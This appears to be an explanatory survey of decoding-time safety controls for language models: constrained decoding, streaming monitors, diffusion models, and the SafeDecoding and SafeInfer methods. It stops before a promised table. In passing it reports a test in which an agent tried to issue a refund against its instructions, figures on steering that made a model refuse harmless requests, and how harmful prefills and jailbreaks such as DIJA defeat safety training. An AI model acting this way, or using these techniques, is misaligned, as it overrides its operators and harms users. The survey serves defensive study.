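# Stopping and constraining language models token by token as a safety control, and as a baseline for moderating diffusion models

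## How language models write text and where a safety control can act

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and picking among them. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write from left to right and choose each token based on the tokens before it. An autoregressive model therefore makes 400 separate choices to write a 400-token answer, and at each one the software around the model can forbid a token, make it less likely, or end the answer.

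Companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the training does not always work. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), providers generally run a separate check on the output. Most of these checks assume that the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models, a newer family, fill in many positions of a text at once and in any order, so the checks have to be adapted for them.

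### One step of generation

A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens for a model that the company made from its autoregressive model Gemma 4. At each step an autoregressive model takes in the prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the response written so far, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative and of any size, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

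pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits, and a high temperature spreads it out.

Take the prefix "To clean the sink, mix the bleach with" and, to keep the arithmetic small, a vocabulary of only four tokens. Bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas, so one of the four is dangerous here. At temperature 1 the invented logits below give these probabilities, rounded to whole percentages:

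| Next token | Logit | Probability | With "vinegar" forbidden | With the logit of "vinegar" lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 3 | 64% | 84% | 81% |
| vinegar | 2 | 24% | 0% | 4% |
| salt | 1 | 9% | 11% | 11% |
| sand | 0 | 3% | 4% | 4% |

Decoding turns such probabilities into text. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), covers the standard ones. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. All of these settings affect safety, but none is a safety control. Halving the temperature in the example cuts the chance of "vinegar" from 24% to 12%, but only because "water" was the most probable token. If "vinegar" had been the most probable, the same change would have made the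 dangerous sentence more likely.

The decoder appends the chosen token to the prefix, and the next step begins. The loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step. With c for the prompt and y for a response of L tokens, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, write it as

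P(y | c) = ∏ P(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to L.

Each factor depends only on the tokens to its left, so changing one token changes the probabilities of everything after it. This is why a small intervention can redirect a whole answer. The decoder also never revises earlier tokens. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) count this as a weakness in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, since an early mistake stays in the text and spreads. But it is mostly convenient for somebody building a safety control, because the text so far is final and can be checked at any moment, in the order the user will read it.

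### Where a control can act

A safety control can first act after the model computes the logits and before a token is chosen. If the control sets the logit of "vinegar" to minus infinity, softmax gives it a probability of exactly zero and divides the probability among the other tokens, as in the fourth column of the table. Constrained decoding does this to every token that would break a fixed rule. Steering raises or lowers logits without forbidding any token outright, as in the last column, where "vinegar" keeps a 4% chance. Neither method requires retraining, but both require access to the logits, which a company that rents a model over the internet may not have. A control at this point can keep a harmful token from ever appearing, but few tokens are harmful by themselves. "Vinegar" is harmless in a salad dressing recipe and is dangerous here only because of the words before it.

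After the decoder chooses a token, a classifier called a streaming monitor can score the response so far and decide whether the model should continue. *FreoStream* (2026) describes the basic loop. At each step, the monitor takes the user's request, the earlier tokens and the new token, and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). One unsafe token ends the response. The monitor uses more context than a ban on a single word does, but it must judge each token without the words that follow. For example, "Mix the bleach with vinegar" could continue with "and leave it for ten minutes" or with "and you will fill the room with chlorine, so never do it".

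Builders can ease this problem by checking less often. *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences, on the grounds that single tokens carry too little meaning and lead to unstable decisions and frequent false alarms. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, Amazon's filter for AI agents runs every 50 characters by default, and a larger interval means larger chunks and fewer checks. However, waiting longer lets the model write more text before it is checked.

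After a halt, the service can leave the response cut off, replace it with a refusal, or use rollback, which deletes the last stretch and generates again from an earlier point. Li and colleagues add a fourth option, handing the request to a different model. The right choice depends a good deal on whether the user has already read the text.

### Streaming, and checking after completion

Services usually show a response while the model is still writing it, so that users don't have to wait for the full text. At 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming responses* gives this wait as the reason for streaming, and warns that streaming makes moderation more difficult because partial text may be harder to evaluate.

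The older way to moderate is to run a classifier over the complete response. The classifier has all the context it could need, but, as Li and colleagues and *Kelp* (2025) both describe, the service must either hold the response back until the check is done, which makes the user wait, or stream it and risk the user reading or copying harmful text before the service withdraws it. For example, developers can request OpenAI's moderation scores together with a response, but the scores arrive only after the full output is available. OpenAI tells developers to review the scores before showing the output to a user, which means giving up streaming.

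Cloud providers offer a compromise by holding back a little text at a time. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default mode, the filter buffers one or more chunks and scans them before releasing them, so the user gets the text slightly late. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends chunks immediately while the scan runs in the background, and blocks the remaining chunks as soon as the scan finds a problem.

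Microsoft offers the same two options, a buffered mode and an asynchronous one. In *Content streaming*, it guarantees that the asynchronous signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the violation, or about 150 to 200 English words. The application must then remove text it has already displayed. In one sample exchange, a user requests the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The words arrive one by one, and the stream stops only after a check on almost 1,000 characters. Microsoft recommends the buffered mode for, among other things, customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing. When it announced the feature, Microsoft limited it to customers approved to modify their content filters.

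A buffer hides the newest text from the user and gives the monitor a few more words of evidence before it must halt or continue. Without a buffer, a monitor that halts during the response may still halt too late, because a thousand characters can hold a complete recipe.

### Models that fill in blanks

Autoregressive models still dominate, but diffusion models are now in commercial use, mainly because they are fast. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, a company announcement from October 2026, reports that its Mercury 3 model generates more than 1,000 tokens a second.

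The simplest kind is the masked diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blank positions and fills them in over several denoising steps. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, one of the best-known examples. At each step, LLaDA predicts a token for every blank at once. The decoder keeps some of these predictions, typically those with the highest probability, and turns the rest back into blanks. A schedule determines how many it keeps. Time runs from 1 (everything blank) to 0 (nothing blank), and in a step from time t to time s, the decoder turns a fraction s/t of the predictions back into blanks, on average. With six positions and three equal steps, that leaves four blanks after the first step, two after the second and none after the third.

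Here is an invented run of that length:

| Steps completed | The response |
|---|---|
| 0 | □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | □ mix □ □ with □ |
| 2 | □ mix □ bleach with vinegar |
| 3 | Never mix the bleach with vinegar |

After two steps the model has written two thirds of the sentence, but the prefix is still empty because the leftmost position is blank. A monitor that reads from the left has nothing to score until the last step, when it gets the entire sentence at once. A monitor that skips the blanks reads "mix bleach with vinegar" after step two and stops the sentence, which the last step would have made a safety warning by adding "Never". The last step could also have added "Just", in which case stopping would have been right. Jeung and colleagues point out that harmful passages can emerge at any position and at any step, and safety methods for diffusion models have to account for this.

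Controls that act before sampling have a different problem. A filter that examines each position separately can pass two words that should not appear together, such as "bleach" and "vinegar", which both arrive in step two. Google DeepMind explains that in its own model, the choice at each position takes account of the current state of the whole text, but not of the choices being made elsewhere in the same step. Kuleshov and colleagues give the harmless example of "she sell", where either "she sells" or "they sell" would have been fine.

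Filled positions can also become blank again. Nie and colleagues use "remasking" to mean returning a low-confidence prediction to a blank within the step that produced it. Kuleshov and colleagues use the term in a more useful sense, to mean turning a position filled in an earlier step back into a blank so that the model predicts it again. Plain masked diffusion needs an added procedure to do this. With such a procedure, a harmful word can appear at one step and disappear a few steps later without any intervention.

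Many diffusion models restore some left-to-right order by working in blocks. *ReMaRL* (2026) distinguishes full-diffusion decoding, which can fill positions anywhere in the answer at each step, from semi-autoregressive decoding, which finishes one block before it starts the next. In semi-autoregressive decoding, there is a real prefix only at the end of each block. Kuleshov and colleagues list block sizes of 16 tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for LLaDA and 256 for DiffusionGemma. DiffusionGemma starts each block from random tokens instead of blanks and revises them in about 12 passes on average, so a monitor that ran early would get a full block of nonsense.

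### Counting hits, misses and delays

Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, and that a control gives these results:

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful responses that the control catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Some papers report the remaining 10% instead, as the missed alarm rate. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that the control stops or alters: 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of stopped responses that really were harmful, 90 of 135, or 67%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number,

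F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.77 here. Li and colleagues mainly report macro F1. To get it, one computes F1 a second time with the harmless responses as the class to find (0.97 in this table) and averages the two, which gives 0.87.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common harm is in the test set. If the same control checks a million responses, of which only 1,000 are harmful, its recall is still 90% and its false alarm rate is still 5%. But it stops 49,950 harmless responses along with 900 harmful ones, so its precision falls below 2%. Test sets often contain far more harm than ordinary traffic does, so a high F1 on a balanced set is little help in predicting how many users will have harmless responses stopped.

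Attack success rate is how often deliberate attempts to obtain harmful output succeed. The rate means little unless the attack is named. Jeung and colleagues tested the same LLaDA model with no added defence and measured 14.6% for plain harmful requests and 82.9% for DIJA, an attack that places adversarial text between the blanks.

Detection delay is the amount of text the model writes between the start of the harmful content and the halt. If the dangerous instructions begin at token 120 and the monitor stops the model at token 150, the delay is 30 tokens. Papers often report instead how much of the response the monitor had read when it stopped the model, a figure that can be low simply because the harm began in the first line. How much harmful text the user reads also depends on whether the system holds text back before showing it. With a buffer of 40 tokens, the user in this example reads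 none of the 30, while in an asynchronous mode the user reads all of them, plus whatever the model writes before the stop signal arrives.

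## Forbidding tokens, phrases and structures outright

In constrained decoding, the decoder has to enforce a rule about the finished text while the text is still incomplete. Incomplete text often breaks the rule even when it could be completed correctly. For example, a half-written record in JSON, a common data format, lacks its closing brackets. A program called a checker therefore tests whether the text so far can still become valid. As *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) defines it, the checker rules out a token only if, once that token is added, no completion of the text would satisfy the constraint.

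### The masking loop

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe the standard loop. At each step:

1. The model computes its probabilities for the next token as usual.
2. The checker appends each token in the vocabulary to the prefix, one at a time, and tests whether the result can still lead to a valid text. It returns a 1 for every token that passes and a 0 for every token that fails. This row of ones and zeros is the mask.
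3. The decoder sets the probability of every failing token to zero.
4. The decoder renormalises, which means that it scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one again, and picks a token from them.

With P for the model's probability and m for the mask, the new probability of token v is

Q(v | prefix) = P(v | prefix) · m(v) / Σᵤ P(u | prefix) · m(u), with u running over the whole vocabulary.

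The end-of-sequence token passes the same test only when the text is complete and valid. A rule can therefore require content as well as forbid it. For example, Maninger and colleagues block the bracket that closes a parameter list until the model has written every required parameter.

If the checker is correct and the response reaches its proper end, the response always satisfies the rule, whatever the prompt, which no classifier can guarantee. This guarantee doesn't hold if the response is cut off by the length limit, and it covers only the rule as written.

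Companies using a model through a service like OpenAI's could not use constrained decoding at first, because these services hid the model's token probabilities, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted. Providers have since added it to their services, and *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes it as widely used in both closed and open-source tools.

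### Why word lists fail

The simplest constraint is a list of banned tokens. The mask is the same at every step, so applying it adds almost no computation. But most words one would want to ban are not single tokens. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a study of how one model's traits pass to another in training, looked up an off-the-shelf blocklist of 403 terms in a model's vocabulary and found only 55 single tokens. The blocklist comes from the picture agency Shutterstock. According to *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), the agency used it to filter autocomplete suggestions and recommendations, a much easier job than judging whole texts.

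A word that has its own token can also be spelled with other tokens. Software normally splits a string into tokens in one standard way, but *The Tokens Remember* (2026) points out that any sequence of tokens that joins up to the same string is a valid tokenisation of it. If an operator bans the token "vinegar", the model can still write "vine" and then "gar". A seven-letter word can be split in 64 ways, counting the unsplit word, and many vocabularies contain enough short pieces to allow most of them. Vocabularies often also have separate tokens for the word with a capital letter or with a space in front. Banning the pieces as well would also block "vineyard" and "garlic".

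A ban on phrases works better if the checker compares characters instead of tokens. It joins the recent tokens into text and blocks any token that would complete the phrase, however the model has split it. The ban still misses misspellings, synonyms and translations, so banning "vinegar" does not block "v1negar", "acetic acid" or the French "vinaigre". *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes the same weakness in filters meant to stop coding assistants such as GitHub's Copilot from reproducing their training data. These filters replace a token that would continue an exact copy, but they let near-copies through.

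The ban also blocks harmless uses, such as salad dressings and safety warnings. Every synonym the operator adds to raise recall also raises the false alarm rate.

### Automata and grammars

More expressive rules need a checker that keeps track of what the model has written. A regular expression is a pattern for strings, such as "four digits, a dash, two digits". Software can turn an ordinary regular expression into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one character at a time and changes state as it reads. The checker then only has to store the current state. A context-free grammar adds nesting, such as the rule that every opening bracket needs its own closing bracket, so its checker has to track which structures are still open.

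| Constraint | What the checker remembers | What it can guarantee | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned tokens | nothing | a given token never appears | the same word in other tokens |
| Banned phrases | the last few characters | an exact string never appears | other spellings, synonyms |
| Regular expression or finite automaton | one of a fixed number of states | a name is on an approved list | nesting of any depth |
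| Context-free grammar | the structures still open | the output is well-formed JSON | a variable used before its declaration |
| Conditions checked by a logic solver | facts derived from the whole prefix | the program never divides by zero | anything nobody can define formally |

Coding models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register a frequently invented name and fill the package with malicious code. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite automaton to prevent this. It compiles the 706,618 names in PyPI, the public index of Python packages, into one automaton. Because the automaton reads characters and the model writes tokens, *PackMonitor* also stores the model's vocabulary as a tree of characters. It walks through the tree and the automaton together to find all the tokens that keep the name valid, and it allows a space or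 line break only after a complete name. It masks all other tokens, but only after an installation command such as "pip install", because masking the whole response would also block ordinary prose.

Liu and colleagues tested five open models in 1,000 rounds each. The mask reduced the share of responses containing an invented package from between 1.8% and 11.6%, depending on the model, to zero. It also made generation take 7% to 28% longer. After fine-tuning, which retrains the model on clean examples, 2.7% of the packages one model recommended were still invented, as were 10.3% of another's. Fine-tuning also cut the first model's score on a standard coding test from 72.6% to 45.7%, while the mask left that score unchanged.

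However, the zero only means that every recommended name was in the index. An attacker's package enters the index as soon as the attacker registers it, and the automaton would allow it after the next update. The design lets a company avoid this by compiling a shorter list of packages it has vetted itself.

Maninger and colleagues apply masking to web API calls, the requests that one program sends to another over the internet. They translate each service's machine-readable specification into regular expressions with some extensions, and the mask allows only the addresses, methods and parameters in the specification. They tested 24 open models on 395 tasks. Without constraints, the models that could produce runnable code invented the address or method in 31% of tasks on average. With constraints this never happened, and the average share of fully correct calls rose from 13% to 28%. The other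 72% either did not run or were allowed calls that did the wrong thing.

The checker slowed generation from about 30 tokens a second to between 7 and 10, although Maninger and colleagues did not optimise it and cite other engines that add almost no delay. They also found that models' output gets through small gaps in the patterns, so they wrote 125 test cases of code that the patterns must accept or reject. One gap remains by design, because the mask cannot control what a variable contains when the model passes one instead of a literal value.

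### How masking distorts the output

A mask guarantees that the output obeys the rule, but it can badly distort how often the model writes each permitted text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the rule forbids tokens that together hold 99% of the probability, while after B it forbids nothing.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a permitted continuation | Product | True share of permitted texts | Share under masking |
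|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 8.3% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 91.7% | 10% |

To get the true share, suppose the model writes 1,000 texts without a mask and we discard those that break the rule. Of the 900 that begin with A, 9 remain, and all 100 that begin with B remain. So 9 of the 109 permitted texts, or 8.3%, begin with A.

With masking, 90% of outputs begin with A instead. At the first step, the checker allows both tokens because A can still lead to a valid text, and the decoder picks A nine times out of ten. After A, the mask removes 99% of the probability, and renormalisation scales the remaining 1% up to 100%. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to the decoder committing to a prefix even when the most probable texts that begin with it are errors.

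Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, measured how a grammar constraint affected the output of Mixtral, an open model. They prompted it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and without constraints it succeeded about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and every five-digit string beginning with 1. Half of the outputs began with 0 and could only be completed as 00000, and the success rate fell to 30%.

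The exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would end up with a valid text:

Q(v | prefix) ∝ P(v | prefix) · c(prefix, v)

Park and colleagues call c the expected future grammaticality. In the example, c is 0.01 after A and 1 after B, which gives the products in the table. Plain masking in effect rounds every c above zero up to 1. Expected future grammaticality is a kind of value function, a forecast of how a text will turn out, which steering methods also use.

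Computing c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is infeasible for a real model. Generating whole texts and discarding the invalid ones avoids the need for c, but it takes about nine attempts per valid text in the example and far more under a strict grammar. Park and colleagues propose the ASAp algorithm, which starts as plain masking. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimates of c for the affected prefixes, so later samples are less likely to start with them. The estimates provably converge to the true values.

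ASAp converges slowly, though. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 tasks. On one programming task ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples against 12 for plain masking, but on another it produced 69 against 363, and on some tasks it had barely improved by the end. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls the algorithm inefficient in practice for this reason. A chat service that generates one answer per request doesn't draw enough samples for it to converge. *GrammarRL* (2026) does the extra computation during training instead. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for the quality of the whole sequence it generates under the mask, which can teach it to avoid openings that the grammar would later force into bad continuations.

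The distortion is also a safety problem. Suppose that A opens a dangerous recipe and that 99% of its continuations contain a banned phrase. With masking, 90% of the outputs are still the recipe, but in one of the few wordings that avoid the phrase, perhaps with a synonym. The exact correction would cut that share to 8.3% by making the model less likely to start the recipe.

### Constraints for secure code

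Code is well suited to testing safety constraints because many insecure coding habits have a known textual form. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, using models that are now several generations old. They assembled 91 programming tasks, each prone to one of 34 known types of security weakness. A program counted as a success only if it passed functional tests and two automatic security analysers found no problems.

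The constraints were phrases that the program had to contain or avoid. For instance, a program that reads from a list at a user-chosen position had to check first that the position exists. The decoder built several candidate programs at once, avoiding tokens that might lead to a banned phrase and forcing pieces of the required phrases into some of the candidates. The table compares this with the same kind of decoding without constraints, except for GPT-4, which Fu and colleagues ran with ordinary top-p sampling.

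| Model | Secure and correct, no constraints | Secure and correct, with constraints | Correct, no constraints | Correct, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 2.7 billion parameters | 34% | 51% | 61% | 61% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 46% | 60% | 78% | 71% |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | 49% | 61% | 82% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | – | 70% | – |

Constraints helped all three open models, and all three then beat GPT-4. But the comparison is uneven, because Fu and colleagues wrote the constraints by hand for each task, knowing which weakness the task was likely to produce, and GPT-4 had no such help. The experiment shows that a decoder can enforce a fix that somebody already knows. However, the larger models wrote fewer working programs under the constraints. The decoder also did not always satisfy the constraints, so Fu and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts to collect 10 programs that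 did.

A deeper difficulty is that an unfinished program often can't be judged secure or insecure. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) gives the example of a program that has not yet cleaned up untrusted input but may still do so further down.

Some errors, however, cannot be fixed by any later line, so a checker can block them as soon as they appear. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) checks for three such errors in the programming language C: dividing by a number that might be zero, using a variable before it has a value, and following a pointer that may lead nowhere. It translates the unfinished program into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that tries to determine whether some completion is free of these errors. In one test, the checker accepted a line that reads from a list when an earlier line made sure that the list existed, and blocked it when the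 earlier line was deleted.

This is much slower than running an automaton. On 77 tasks, the solver typically rejected a bad token within two milliseconds, but approving a good one took between one and two seconds. Between 22% and 25% of the checks hit a five-second limit without an answer. The operator must then either reject tokens that may be fine or accept unverified ones. Maghera and colleagues accepted them and relied on later checks of the whole prefix. If a later check failed, their system could not go back and find the token at fault. They conclude that checking at the end of each statement is more practical than checking every token.

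### Constraints on what an agent does

AI agents act by writing tool calls, short structured commands that other software executes. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that enforces rules about the order of these calls, such as "confirm who the customer is before opening an order". An operator writes each rule in a small formal language. The system records every call and its result, and while the model is writing a new call, a solver checks whether adding it to the record would break a rule. If it would, the system goes back and has the model generate a different call. With closed models, whose probabilities are not all available, the system regenerates calls in larger pieces.

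Kamath and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In one case, a user demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund against its instructions, and the constraint blocked the tool call.

| Model | Followed the rules, unconstrained | Followed the rules, constrained | Completed the task within the rules, unconstrained | Completed the task within the rules, constrained |
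|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% figure is guaranteed, because no call that breaks a written rule ever runs. The task completion figures are more informative, since the constraints could have left the agents stuck. Both agents finished slightly more tasks with the constraints than without them.

### Which safety rules a checker can enforce

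Constrained decoding suits a safety rule if a program can decide, without any judgement, whether a text obeys it. Such rules include format requirements, lists of allowed functions, packages or web addresses, and restrictions on the order of tool calls. A ban on a secret string such as a password also qualifies, but it covers only the exact string, so a model can still write the password backwards or with a space after each letter. Lists of what is allowed are harder to evade than lists of what is banned, because they also exclude new spellings of a forbidden item.

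Whether advice is dangerous depends on what the words mean together and on who is asking, and nobody has written a grammar that allows only harmless advice. Even with a perfect definition of dangerous advice, a checker would block a token only when every possible completion breaks the rule. It would have to allow "Mix the bleach with vinegar", because the sentence can still turn into a warning. To stop such a sentence early, a control has to estimate how it will probably end, and the estimate will sometimes be wrong.

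The guarantee also depends on who writes the constraint. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) shows that a constraint supplied by an untrusted user can make a model less safe.

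## Steering the choice of the next token away from harm

A steering method estimates how likely each candidate token is to lead to a safe response, and adjusts the token's probability accordingly.

### The ideal rule

Suppose a model writes a very large number of responses from the same prefix, and we discard all those that turn out to be unsafe. Bayes' rule gives the share of the remaining responses in which token v comes next:

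P(v | prefix, safe) = P(v | prefix) · V(prefix, v) / V(prefix)

V(prefix, v) is the chance that the response ends up safe if the model writes token v and then continues as usual. V(prefix) is the same chance before the model picks the next token. Since V(prefix) is the same for every candidate token, the rule multiplies each token's probability by V(prefix, v) and renormalises. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) call V the value function in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*.

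This rule has the same form as the exact correction for masking in the previous section. In the A/B example, where V is 0.01 after A and 1 after B, it also gives A its correct share of 8.3%.

The rule is also exact for whole responses. At each step, it multiplies the chosen token's probability by the V after that token and divides it by the V before. Over a full response these factors cancel, leaving the last V divided by the first. The last V is 1 if the response is safe and 0 if it is not. Unsafe responses therefore never appear, and every safe response becomes more likely by the same factor, about 9 in the example. The factors cancel because the model picks one token at a time, which a diffusion model does not do.

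As with the correction for masking, computing V exactly is infeasible, and it would also require someone to judge whether each finished text is safe. Steering methods therefore estimate V. If the estimate for A were 0.1 instead of 0.01, A's share would rise from 8.3% to 47%. Underestimating V for a harmless token pushes the model away from a good answer without improving safety. Renormalising cancels an error only if the error scales every candidate's V by the same factor.

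### Classifiers, experts and anti-experts

Early methods steered towards simple attributes such as a polite tone. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses a classifier trained to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute. It multiplies the model's probabilities by this prediction, which is the ideal rule with an estimated V.

DExperts, from the same year, replaced the classifier with two small models, an expert trained on desirable text and an anti-expert trained on undesirable text. It raised the probability of tokens to which the expert gave a higher probability than the anti-expert did. Bayes' rule explains why this works. If V is 0.9, the odds of an unsafe ending are 1 to 9. A token that is ten times as common at that point in unsafe responses as in safe ones raises those odds to 10 to 9 and lowers V to 0.47.

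### SafeDecoding

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) applied the expert idea to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They noticed that even when a jailbreak succeeds, words that would open a refusal, such as "Sorry", are still among the model's most probable first tokens, so raising their probabilities moderately can make one of them the top choice.

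To build the expert, they had the model answer 36 harmful requests, used GPT-4 to pick out the answers that really were refusals, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on those. During decoding, both models compute their probabilities. The decoder considers only tokens that rank high in both lists, and it lengthens the lists until they have at least five tokens in common. With P for the original model's probability and E for the expert's, it then computes

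Q(v | prefix) ∝ P(v | prefix) + α · (E(v | prefix) − P(v | prefix))

Setting α to 1 gives the expert's probabilities. Xu and colleagues set it to 3, which moves the original model's probabilities three times as far in the same direction. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 60% and "Sorry" 20%, the expert gives them 45% and 35%, and the two models agree on all other tokens. "Sure" then falls to 60 + 3 × (45 − 60) = 15%, and "Sorry" rises to 65%.

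SafeDecoding does this only for the first two tokens, and then the original model continues alone. Xu and colleagues explain that steering every token could make the answers too cautious and that running two models throughout would be slow. They also cite earlier work in which forcing a model to begin with an agreeable phrase was enough to make it comply with a harmful request.

They tested six jailbreaks. On Vicuna, an open model with weak safety training, attack success rates fell from between 40% and 100% to between 0% and 9%. On Llama 2, which has stronger safety training, the highest rate fell from 32% to 4%. The average time per token rose by 7% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama 2. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2.

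The attack success rates somewhat overstate how effective SafeDecoding is, because Xu and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the response contained a stock refusal phrase, and SafeDecoding works by making the model open with one. They report that in 31 of 250 responses, the model refused at first and then complied. Still, some of the improvement is real, because GPT-4 also rated the responses as much less harmful. For one attack on Vicuna, the average rating fell from 4.7 to 1.12 on a scale from 1 to 5.

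In *SAFEINFER*, a second team (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) found a larger problem with SafeDecoding. On XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, SafeDecoding raised Llama 2's rate of excessive refusal from 17.8% to 80.3%. They do not explain clearly how they counted refusals, but the increase is too large to ignore. MT-Bench would hardly show this increase because its tasks, such as writing, maths and coding, seldom sound dangerous.

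### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Steering two tokens can change a whole answer partly because ordinary safety training works mainly on the first few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma models with versions that had received no safety training. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much the models' next-token probabilities differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that.

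They also showed that starting an answer with a refusal can almost replace safety training. Without that training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When they made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. A harmful opening has the opposite effect. The safety-trained chat model almost never complied with such requests, but it produced harmful content in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when given the first 40.

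*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training predicts the rest of it well, so training on the later tokens changes it little. The pattern seems to hold for newer models too, since *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training this way.

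SafeDecoding stops steering early, so it is poorly suited to catching harm that begins late, such as a working recipe on the second page of a story that opens innocently. Leaving it on would probably not help much. Xu and colleagues found that steering more than two tokens made little further difference, as one would expect if an expert trained on refusals differs from the original model mainly in how it begins a response. Lyu and colleagues found that a model can turn to harmful content even after a long refusal, and that it then tends to keep producing such content.

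Better training can extend the protection. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 examples, many of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then broke off into a refusal. When a response already began with five harmful tokens, the fine-tuned model continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases, compared with 42% before. With 40 harmful tokens, the rate fell from 57% to 4.5%. The model's win rate in a general quality comparison fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another training method, which nearly tripled the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. An operator who can't retrain the model needs a control that works throughout the response.

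### Subtracting a harmful model

Banerjee and colleagues' method, SafeInfer, steers every token in two ways. First, it averages the model's internal activations over examples of harmful questions with safe answers, and adds the average to the activations at an early layer whenever the model runs. Second, it uses an anti-expert, a copy of the model fine-tuned on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. For each possible next token, the decoder takes the higher of the model's and the anti-expert's probabilities and subtracts a multiple of it from the model's own score, so the tokens that the anti-expert favours lose the most.

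With Llama 2, SafeInfer reduced the share of harmful answers from 49.1% to 3.6% on a sample of about 200 of the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues used. SafeDecoding reached 6.4%. The subtraction alone achieved almost all of SafeInfer's reduction, lowering the share to 5.5%, while the activations alone lowered it to 23.6%. Excessive refusals on XSTest rose only slightly, from 17.8% to 20.1%. SafeInfer did much worse with Mistral, another open model, where between 22% and 48% of answers were still harmful, depending on the test set. To use SafeInfer, an operator also has to create a model that readily answers harmful questions and keep it from leaking.

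### Filtering by value

Einbinder and colleagues ask how to use an imperfect estimate of V without making harmless answers worse. Several earlier methods multiply each token's probability by exp(λV), where a larger λ steers more strongly. This changes the probabilities of all tokens at every step, even when nothing is wrong. It also magnifies errors in the estimates of V. If they are off by up to 0.1 and λ is 10, as much as 46% of the probability can end up on the wrong tokens.

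Value-filtered decoding instead removes every token whose V is below a threshold c and renormalises the probabilities of the rest. The table applies the three rules to the bleach example, using invented values of V and rounding the results to whole percentages.

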